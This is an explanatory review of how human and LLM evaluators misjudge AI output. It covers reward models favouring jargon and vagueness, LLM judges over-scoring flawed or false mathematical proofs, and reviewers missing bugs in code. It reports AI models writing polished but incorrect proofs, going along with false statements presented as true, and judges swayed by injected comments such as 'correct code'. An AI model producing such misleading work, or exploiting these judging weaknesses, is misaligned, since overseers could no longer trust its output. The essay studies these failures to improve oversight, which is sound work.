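*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested the effect of jargon in AI answers by comparing rewrites of the same text. GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions for a technically proficient audience, then rewrote them again in everyday language. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people compared each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

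People preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, while four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 scored it higher in 47.5%. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. They would have disagreed on about 49% if their choices had been unrelated to people's, so their scores on these pairs gave practically no information about which version people preferred.

People's dislike of jargon here agrees with Oppenheimer's results, since the rewriting was meant to keep the content the same. But the questions came from a general chatbot site, and the plain versions were written for non-experts. Specialists asking technical questions might prefer precise terms.

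The reward models may have learned to tolerate jargon from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, human raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. Those answers could have differed in many other ways. Good technical answers probably contain more technical terms, which would make jargon a weak sign of quality in ordinary data even if readers dislike jargon itself.

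The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which GPT-4o had added jargon to the worse answer. This lowered the models' preference for jargon by 25.8 percentage points and their disagreement with people by 17.0 points, with almost no change in their RewardBench scores. The training also teaches a model to treat jargon as a sign of a worse answer, which could be a mistake where technical terms are needed.

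Vagueness was a bigger problem. The vague versions touched on many aspects of a topic without saying much about any, and the reward models preferred them about 61% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges because the questions concerned language-processing research, so the judges knew what the study was testing. The paper suggests that vague statements may escape penalties in training because they are harder to prove false.

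Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models) also favoured vague answers more than people did. Their preferences differed most from people's on vagueness and length, and less on jargon. The comparisons measured only preference, and a vague answer can be true, so they don't show that jargon or vagueness leads evaluators to accept wrong answers.

### From appeal to correctness

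Hosking and colleagues did ask crowdworkers about errors. They varied how assertive the answers were, and also told models to write either in simple words, as if to a child, or in long words and technical terms, as if they were experts. The crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in the simple and complex answers, but the researchers' own checks found fewer in the complex ones. So there's no sign that complex language hid mistakes, as assertive language seemed to, and if anything it was a valid cue to accuracy that the crowdworkers didn't use.

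People still thought the complex answers were better. Rated complexity correlated with overall quality at 0.53, though this could be partly because good answers contain more detail. Dr. Fox's students similarly gave him high marks while mostly denying that they had learned anything. Evaluators can like technical or impressive material without believing it, which is a good reason not to treat ratings of satisfaction or quality as measures of how often they accept an answer.

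This separation may not hold when the evaluator can't check the substance. An untrained person marking a psychology explanation right or wrong is in much the same position as the novices in Weisberg and colleagues' study. Irrelevant neuroscience should matter much less when a question has a short answer and a reference solution, because the grader doesn't need to judge the explanation.

Even Weisberg and colleagues' bad explanations were poor accounts of real phenomena, not wrong answers to questions. A direct test would need to have evaluators accept or reject right and wrong answers, each in plain and technical versions of equal length. It would also need to separate technical words that replace plain ones from technical claims that add apparent evidence, since people seem to dislike the substituted words but are sometimes impressed by the added claims.

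## How do flawed mathematical proofs get accepted?

Proofs are hard to evaluate because a single gap can void the whole argument. A grader who checks 19 steps of a 20-step proof and skips the false one will accept an invalid proof. Many proofs also have no final answer to compare with a known one, and mathematicians leave out steps by convention. When a writer says "clearly", the missing step may be a line of routine algebra or the idea the theorem depends on.

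### One bluffed step

The following proof is meant to show that if everyone at a party has at least one friend there, a chain of friends links every guest to every other. It uses induction, which establishes the smallest case and then shows that each case implies the next.

1. With two guests, each must be the other's friend, so they are linked.
2. Suppose the claim holds for every party of n guests, and take a party of n + 1 in which everyone has a friend.
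3. Clearly, we can send one guest home so that everyone left still has a friend present. By step 2, those n guests are linked.
4. Clearly, the guest who went home is linked to the others too, having had a friend among them.

The claim is false. If two pairs of friends attend and neither pair knows the other, everyone has a friend there, but no chain of friends connects the pairs. Step 4 really is routine, but step 3 fails because sending any of these four guests home leaves that guest's friend without a friend at the party. The claim holds for parties of two or three, so a checker who tried only those would find nothing wrong.

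To catch the error, a checker has to spell out the claim in step 3, that every such party includes someone who can leave without stranding anybody. The checker can then ask which earlier result supports the claim and look for the smallest party where the claim is false.

The wording doesn't show whether the step is true. Suppose the theorem were instead that n guests who are all linked must have at least n − 1 friendships among them. A proof could say that clearly we can send one guest home and leave the rest linked, and this time it would be true. If we pick any guest as host and send home whoever is furthest from the host, counting along the shortest chain of friends, everyone else can still reach the host without that person.

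### Generous marks for weak proofs

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Six LLM judges then marked proofs with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. On average, their marks differed from the experts' by:

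| Judge | Without grading material | With reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 |

Without the material, o3 over-scored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points and gave strong proofs about 0.8 points less than it did with the material. Uncertainty alone could produce much of this pattern, since an unsure grader tends to give scores near the middle of the scale and a proof worth 0 can only be over-scored. The proofs averaged less than 2.5 points, so a judge that always gave 3.5 would over-score by at least 1 point on average, slightly more than o3 did. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o over-scored by far more.

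Experts gave another set of proofs, written by two weaker models, an average of less than 1 point. Without aid, o3's grades were off by 1.76 points on average, a larger error than if it had given every proof zero.

Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the material differed most, by at least 4 points. They found that 80% of these proofs combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental logical errors. Without the material, o3 gave one Putnam competition proof 7 points and called it "essentially correct". With the material, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

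This is suggestive, but there is no count of how many of the other proofs were just as polished. According to *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), LLMs often write elegant-looking but incorrect proofs when they fail to solve a problem. If most failed proofs look sophisticated, most of the worst-graded ones will too. A better test would compare plain and polished versions of the same flawed proof. The closest results so far give little evidence that polish misleads graders. Standardising the format hardly helped the judge in *RealMath-Eval*, and persuasive sentences had only small effects on mathematics marks in Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

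There is better evidence that judges struggle to grade proofs for problems they can't solve. On problems where o3 scored 2 or less as a prover, it over-scored proofs by 1.4 points when grading without the material. On problems it could solve, it scored proofs 0.9 points lower without the material than with it.

The researchers' best grader, ProofGrader, combines five runs of o3 with full grading material. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Some of the over-scored proofs followed the marking scheme's structure but relied on a false central claim. In others, ProofGrader treated a false claim as if it only lacked justification, or accepted an elaborate framework without checking its conditions. When it scored proofs too low, it sometimes required reasons for trivial steps, or penalised a false start that the writer had abandoned before giving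 a valid proof.

### Planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and introduced flaws meant to lose particular points. The resulting benchmark, Trojan-Bench, contains 48 solutions. Two experts independently marked each one from 0 to 7, then agreed on a final mark.

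The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the share of solutions that get mark i from one grader and j from the other, and E is the share expected if the two graders' marks were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point one. Kappa also falls when one grader is more lenient than the other. If each grader's marks have a standard deviation of 2 and one grader always gives exactly 2 points more than the other, kappa is 1 − 4/12, or 0.67, even though both rank the proofs identically.

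The experts' kappa was 0.76. The main comparison covered 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They averaged 0.41 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and none reached 0.70. Without those materials, the average was 0.33 and no model exceeded 0.53. With only 48 solutions, each kappa near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the experts' lead over the best model could be partly due to chance, but their lead over a typical model is much too large for chance to explain.

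The experts gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within a point of each other on 85%. In the study by Ma and colleagues, graders came within a point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that had two graders, but they could also consult an AI-generated judgment. Both studies treat the experts' final marks as correct, so neither can show how often a flawed proof fools experts.

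### When a marking scheme backfires

On Trojan-Bench, the 14 models over-scored solutions by about 1.5 points on average with the grading material and under-scored them by about 0.5 without it. (One appendix reverses these directions, but the main results and the study's definition of bias imply the reading given here.) The models ranked the solutions better with the material, but their average error stayed at about 2 points. In signal detection terms, the material seems to have made them both more sensitive and more lenient.

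The most extreme cases involved weaker graders. GPT-5 Mini gave one solution an average of 2.94 points without the reference solution and marking scheme, and 7.00 with them, while the human mark was 1. Without them, it wrote that the solution asserted a key inequality "without clear derivation", but with them it called the same step "clear and valid" and gave full marks in all 16 attempts. Kimi K2.5 went from 0.69 to 7.00 on a solution worth 0. Ospanov and colleagues picked these examples because the gaps were so large. Across all 48 solutions, GPT-5 Mini's kappa fell only from 0.46 to 0.42. The models received the reference solution and marking scheme together, so either could have caused the change.

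The researchers think weak graders accept flawed proofs because they check each solution against the marking scheme one item at a time. If the scheme awards points for using Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, a solution that mentions the theorem gets them even if it applies it to the wrong objects. On another problem, GPT-5 Mini rejected the solution's definition of a graph but still gave partial credit for later steps that depended on it. A grader who marked the party proof item by item would reward the base case, the induction set-up and step 4, even though they don't prove the result without step 3.

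Ospanov and colleagues say this doesn't happen with larger models, but one of their own examples contradicts them. Gemini 3 Pro penalised a wrong definition but still gave full credit for the steps built on it, averaging 5.25 points for a solution worth 0. A majority vote of 16 attempts made no difference, because most of the attempts repeated the same mistake. Making the model defend every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge the defences helped more, raising Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cutting its over-scoring from 1.4 points to 0.3.

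In the ProofGrader study, by contrast, every judge graded less generously when given grading material. Models wrote those proofs from scratch, whereas Trojan-Bench's solutions are altered copies of correct ones, so they resemble the reference solution even where they are wrong. This probably makes it especially misleading to judge them by how well they match the reference.

### University-level proofs

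*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) tested seven LLM judges on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. The study's 48 expert graders passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows results for three of the judges. For Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro, the share of sound proofs passed is calculated from the published pass rates.

| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs passed | d′ | c |
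|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 98% | 1.30 | −1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 88% | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 91% | 1.66 | −0.53 |

By this calculation, Llama was only slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. It passed almost twice as many flawed proofs mostly because it was more lenient. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate came closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as the best alignment. But it wrongly passed about 13% of all proofs and wrongly failed about 8%, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall rate. Many of the flawed proofs also fell just short of passing, since a proof needed a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

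A proof's appearance seems to have slightly affected the marks some judges gave. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The correlations were only 0.16 and 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no such pattern.

The judges were sometimes too strict. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that experts accept proofs that leave out standard steps, as is usual in this field, while the models deduct points for the omissions. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama over-scored by 0.36, which suggests that a judge can also accept too little detail when the missing steps aren't routine.

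### Proofs of false statements

Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, so a judge that accepts one is always wrong. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) turned 501 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements and asked 11 models to prove them. For example, "prove that P(x) has a nonreal root" became "prove that P(x) has no nonreal root". GPT-5 produced a supposed proof in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%.

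On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 38.4% of the time. The rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. Most of the other models also accepted the false version more often when they couldn't solve the original. Similarly, o3 was more lenient when judging proofs on problems it couldn't solve.

The wording of the request caused much of the problem. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the problem before solving it, its rate of accepting false statements fell by 34.4 points. The models evidently had some ability to notice the falsehood but often didn't use it when the user presented the statement as true.

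Judges only partly filtered out the false proofs. In one test, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem, then compared them in a knockout tournament to pick the best. This lowered the share of false proofs from 55.5% to about 50%, while perfect choices would have lowered it to about 43%. The study didn't test whether people would have believed the false proofs.

### Steps that escape notice

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could detect a single flawed step. It took 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and had an LLM rewrite one step in each so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed. GPT-4.1 accepted 17.3% of the altered steps, o4-mini 8.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.3%. But DeepSeek also rejected 29.6% of the original, correct steps, compared with 11.4% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek was stricter overall, but it distinguished altered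 steps from correct ones no better than GPT-4.1 did (both had a d′ of about 2.15). o4-mini distinguished them best, with a d′ of about 2.66.

Judges did worse with whole solutions. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the correct solutions. A verdict of "flawed" is therefore much stronger evidence of an error if the judge can identify which step fails and explain why.

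Procedural wording such as "let", "cancel", "substitute" and "just need" was unusually common in the altered steps that o4-mini accepted. These steps also contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught. The wording might make a step sound routine, or it might just occur in steps with less to calculate. o4-mini missed only about 36 steps, and the researchers didn't vary the wording separately, so we can't tell from this data which explanation is right.

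The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution, the three judges still rated completeness at 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 on average, while GPT-4.1, which could see what was missing, gave an average of 2.2. These reference scores come from a model rather than people, and some of the deleted steps may have been easy to fill in. Still, the gap suggests that a solution can lose much of its reasoning and seem complete to a judge.

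### What a formal checker ignores

Many of the major theorems that AI models proved in 2026 come with formal proofs, which avoid most of these problems. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise computer language. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results, so the author can't skip a step by writing "clearly". Other software can fill in routine steps, but it has to supply a full argument for the core program to check.

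Elegant structure and confident wording therefore make no difference to Lean. It would accept step 4 of the party proof once a few lines of detail were added, but it would reject step 3 because no valid argument for that step exists.

A person must still check that the formal statement says what the author claims. Let F(x, y) mean that x and y are two different guests who are friends, and compare these conditions:

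$$\forall x\,\exists y\;F(x,y) \qquad\qquad \exists y\,\forall x\neq y\;F(x,y)$$

The left-hand condition means that everyone has a friend at the party, while the right-hand one means that some guest is friends with everybody else. In the second case, a chain of friends links all the guests, and Lean would accept a proof. An author who wrote that condition by mistake, under the title "Everyone with a friend is linked", would have a valid proof of a different theorem. Besides the condition, a reader has to check the definitions behind the symbols and make sure that the author hasn't added an assumption or left a step unproved. Lean can list any added assumptions and flags unproved steps.

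Two results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, differ in whether they assume an outside force. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that solutions can reach infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported it in September 2026 in *Why would you ruin your career?*. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Someone who knew only that the proof checker Lean had accepted a "Navier–Stokes blowup" proof couldn't tell which theorem had been proved.

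Much of the new mathematics still has no formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. These withdrawals are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because one day is too short to read hundreds of papers. A proof checker would normally reject a sign error inside a formal proof, but it could accept one in the formal statement if the altered statement happened to be true.

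The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable proof code. Evaluators have to read the nearly 400 others for gaps. They also have less help than the judges in these benchmarks, because a newly proved theorem usually has no reference solution or marking scheme. According to Ospanov and colleagues, writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution is an unsolved problem.

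## Does hard-to-read code hide its bugs from reviewers?

Hard-to-read code takes longer to understand, but there is little direct evidence that it makes reviewers miss more bugs. There is better evidence that clean-looking code can hide bugs from reviewers. Reviewers can also run code, which they can't do with most written proofs. This helps a great deal, but a program can pass every test they think of and still have a bug.

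### Three ways to find a bug

The Python function below should report whether two bookings of the same room overlap.

```python
def overlaps(start1, end1, start2, end2):
    """Return True if the two bookings share any time."""
    if start1 <= start2 < end1:   # second starts during the first
        return True
    if start1 < end2 <= end1:     # second ends during the first
        return True
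    return False
```

It is short and its names are clear, but it has a bug. A reviewer could look for it in three ways:

| Method | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| Read the code and compare its logic with the task | Tangled code, or a mistaken idea that seems natural |
| Scan for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list | Errors that don't follow a familiar pattern |
| Run tests | Inputs that nobody thought to try |

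Scanning the code doesn't reveal the bug, and neither do three simple tests. The function correctly returns True for bookings from 9 to 11 and 10 to 12, False for 9 to 11 and 13 to 14, and True for 9 to 12 and 10 to 11. But it wrongly returns False when the first booking runs from 10 to 11 and the second from 9 to 12. The second booking covers the whole of the first, so it neither starts nor ends during the first. To catch the bug by reading, a reviewer has to notice that the code leaves out this case.

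Tangled code mainly makes the logic harder to follow, so reviewers rely more on tests. This seems to have happened with the less modular programs in the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, although a limit on program length may have encouraged that dense style.

### Counting the paths through a program

The best-known measure of how tangled code is, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through it. Thomas McCabe introduced it in 1976. If we draw a function as a graph, with N boxes for its steps and E arrows for the possible moves between them, its complexity is

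$$M = E - N + 2$$

The booking function has six boxes (two "if" tests, three returns and an exit) and seven arrows, so M = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. A quicker method is to count the decisions and add one. Names and comments don't affect M, and two "if" tests add the same amount to it whether they are nested or one follows the other.

Code complexity is only weakly linked to measured comprehension. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) reviews several earlier studies. One concluded that none of the metrics it tested, including cyclomatic complexity, accurately captured how understandable code was. Another found small correlations between code features and understanding, and a third found none. Complexity did correlate with students' performance on exam questions that asked them to trace code.

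The measure agrees better with people's opinions. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023), the measure correlated moderately with how hard developers said code was to understand. But these ratings were unrelated to whether the developers perceived a design problem in the code.

### Names, nesting and comments

Experiments on variable names and nesting have often measured speed. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Hofmeister and others that found shorter variable names take longer to comprehend. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which less nesting reduced the time people spent looking at code, and another study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Together, these two studies suggest that a hurried reviewer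 could miss bugs in nested code, but neither shows this directly.

*Investigating the Readability of Test Code* (Urbanke and Ramler, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which readability factors had a significant effect on readability in only half of the test cases.

The evidence on comments is more direct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, judged assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that checks a result and raises an error if the check fails. Participants saw a short function with its documentation and decided whether the assertion correctly described the function's behaviour.

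Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of −0.33. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on the wrong ones they accepted.

The most deceptive assertion was for a function that returns the items two lists share, without repeats. The assertion looked reasonable but failed if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the people who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted that version. These percentages are rough because each assertion received about 14 judgements on average.

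Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, seemed to reduce it. Accuracy was 54.3% with vague comments and 62.7% with none, though only the difference between vague and exact comments was statistically significant (p = 0.037, without correction for multiple tests). Vague comments also made people more confident than no comments did (4.25 against 3.99).

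In a statistical analysis, complexity didn't explain why people judged the wrong assertions less accurately than the correct ones, though the wrong ones were slightly more complex (4.85 against 4.28). In a follow-up where ten programmers thought aloud, the easier assertions tended to be ones they could compare with the documentation clause by clause. This comparison works well when a clause is missing or plainly different, but less well when every clause seems to match and the error lies in how they combine.

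### What sways LLM judges

Moon and colleagues tested whether appearance affects how LLM judges assess code. They took one right and one wrong human-written solution to each of 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, and removed the comments. They then changed how the solutions looked without changing what they did. Two of the six judges accepted these shares of the Python solutions:

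| Change to the code | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: wrong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
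| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

The comment "correct code" made both judges more lenient but no worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. By these figures, their sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, from 1.36 to 1.44 for GPT-4o and from 1.23 to 1.34 for Claude.

The random names are the closest test here of whether unreadable code hides bugs from LLM judges. They also made these two judges more lenient, and d′ fell by 0.04 to 0.12 for the four judges in the main results, though falls this small could be due to chance. In a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash became stricter when the code author's names were replaced with single random letters, but more lenient when they were replaced with long meaningless names.

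Adding one unused function to the code had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the share of wrong solutions that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. Gemini also accepted more correct solutions (89.3%, up from 79.7%), so its ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed.

Comments that misdescribed the code made judges reject more solutions of both kinds. This is fairly reasonable, since the comments suggested that the programmer had solved a different problem. A more dangerous comment would describe exactly what the task requires when the code doesn't do it, like the description at the top of the booking function. Moon and colleagues didn't test comments like that.

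These judges are now old, but newer work also finds that cues can sway verdicts on code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added cues to the judge's instructions, not to the code. The judges, two based on Qwen and one on GPT, chose between a good and a bad piece of code. Their accuracy rose when the cues favoured the good code and fell, often by a lot, when they favoured the bad code. Distracting text alone cut the GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.5% to 62.5%.

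### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Current models still accept many plausible patches that may be wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches passed a benchmark's own tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, of which the table shows the lowest and highest:

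| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low → high effort | Right patches accepted, low → high effort | d′, low → high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% → 45% | 94% → 94% | 1.13 → 1.69 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% → 49% | 94% → 91% | 1.18 → 1.39 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% → 51% | 94% → 89% | 0.80 → 1.18 |

Extra effort seems to have made the models better at telling right patches from wrong ones, not just stricter. Whenever a model skipped its reasoning step, it accepted the patch.

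These acceptance rates may overstate the problem. An AI judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checked, and that it clearly did for only six. Accepting some of those 32 patches may therefore have been right. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI reviewers.

Bugs that people miss before merging a change are apparently also harder for AI reviewers to find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5's top five findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, but 64.2% of those discovered afterwards.

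Some bugs aren't visible in the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted errors that broke a professional convention, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the convention was to count actual days. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these errors, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the convention. Making such code more readable wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the convention.

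### How people review AI-written code

Programmers say they are wary of AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 158 of 225 reviewers said AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) were harder to approve than human-written ones. Of those 158, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 27% mentioned the size of the changes.

Records of real reviews show that people scrutinized AI pull requests less over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such requests on GitHub in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

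Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. But reviewers who find fewer problems will also approve more and comment less. The AI agents may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar change at a company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The added pull requests were larger, each reviewer handled about twice as many, and human reviewers more often approved without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so there's no sign that more bugs got through. But automated reviewers had taken over much of the checking by then, and some bugs may not have surfaced yet.

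Review comments have also become rarer in open-source AI research projects. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

Labelling code as AI-written has had modest effects. Khojah and colleagues showed 32 software practitioners human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements suggested they didn't read it more thoroughly. The study didn't measure whether they found more bugs.

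In an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*) found no detectable effect of saying that the author of the code had used AI. But the engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they were told its author was junior. Being told this didn't change how many comments they left.

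Older studies looked at people who write code with AI help. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that developers using an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, yet rated their solutions as more secure. But an experiment with 58 people found only marginal differences in security, and one with 25 found that GitHub's Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

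### When passing tests should reassure a reviewer

Over half of the researchers surveyed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) said they evaluated AI-written code by running it. A passing test is reassuring because it depends on what the program does, regardless of how the code looks.

Passing the tests is more reassuring when the tests catch more of the wrong programs. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are right, and right programs always pass. If the tests catch 90% of the wrong ones, 94% of the programs that pass are right. If they catch only 30%, that share falls to 68%.

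Passing tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when the tests share its mistaken assumptions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* points out that an AI-written test can repeat such an assumption from the code it checks. Only 15% of the reviewers in that survey said they would trust the logic of AI-written code because its tests passed. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) were also less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed automated tests.

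Benchmark tests also miss some bugs. Shen and colleagues report that the stricter tests rejected 18.6% of the patches that had passed the original tests, though some of those rejections were probably unfair.

More varied tests would quickly expose the bug in the booking function. If all four times are random and different, the second booking completely covers the first, which triggers the bug, in one case out of six. Three random tests would miss the bug 58% of the time, but twenty would miss it less than 3% of the time. Someone still has to know the right answer to each test, unless the reviewer checks a general rule instead. For example, swapping the two bookings should never change the answer, but with this function it does in a third of random cases.

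## Do expertise and more time protect evaluators?

Experts usually accept fewer wrong AI answers than novices, but they still accept some. In several experiments, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of trained physicians, and in one study most scientists overlooked invented references in answers about their own papers. More time should also help, at least for people who can recognise an error when they see one, but few studies have varied how much time evaluators get.

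### Three kinds of expertise

An expert may know the answer already, be able to check it, or have experience of how AI models go wrong. These abilities don't always go together. A cardiologist might spot a wrong drug dose at once without knowing that chatbots invent references. A programmer who uses chatbots daily might know to look for invented references but be unable to judge whether a real one supports a medical claim.

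| Expertise | Cues it should neutralise | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the answer | Nearly all of them, including confident wording, length and citations | Wrong details around a right conclusion |
| Being able to check | Jargon, skipped steps and irrelevant sources | Errors that take too long to reach, and missing evidence |
| Experience with AI errors | Invented references and fluent text with little content | Unfamiliar kinds of error |

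Earlier experiments fit the first two rows. When Fan and colleagues' participants relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers much more than wrong ones. Irrelevant neuroscience didn't impress the experts in Weisberg and colleagues' study.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone can have the first two kinds of expertise and still miss errors. Ten scientists and engineers at a NASA research centre, with 10 to 45 years of experience, each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. Mixtral 8x7B, an old open-weight model, answered them using passages from the papers. In a two-hour session, the experts read the answers for the first time and described their reactions aloud.

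All ten experts noticed, without prompting, that the model had misinterpreted a paper. One objected to a technical-sounding answer that said a diffractive optic works through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, when these optics work by diffraction. Yet when answers included full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them. Another found a citation error by chance, because the model had got that expert's own name wrong.

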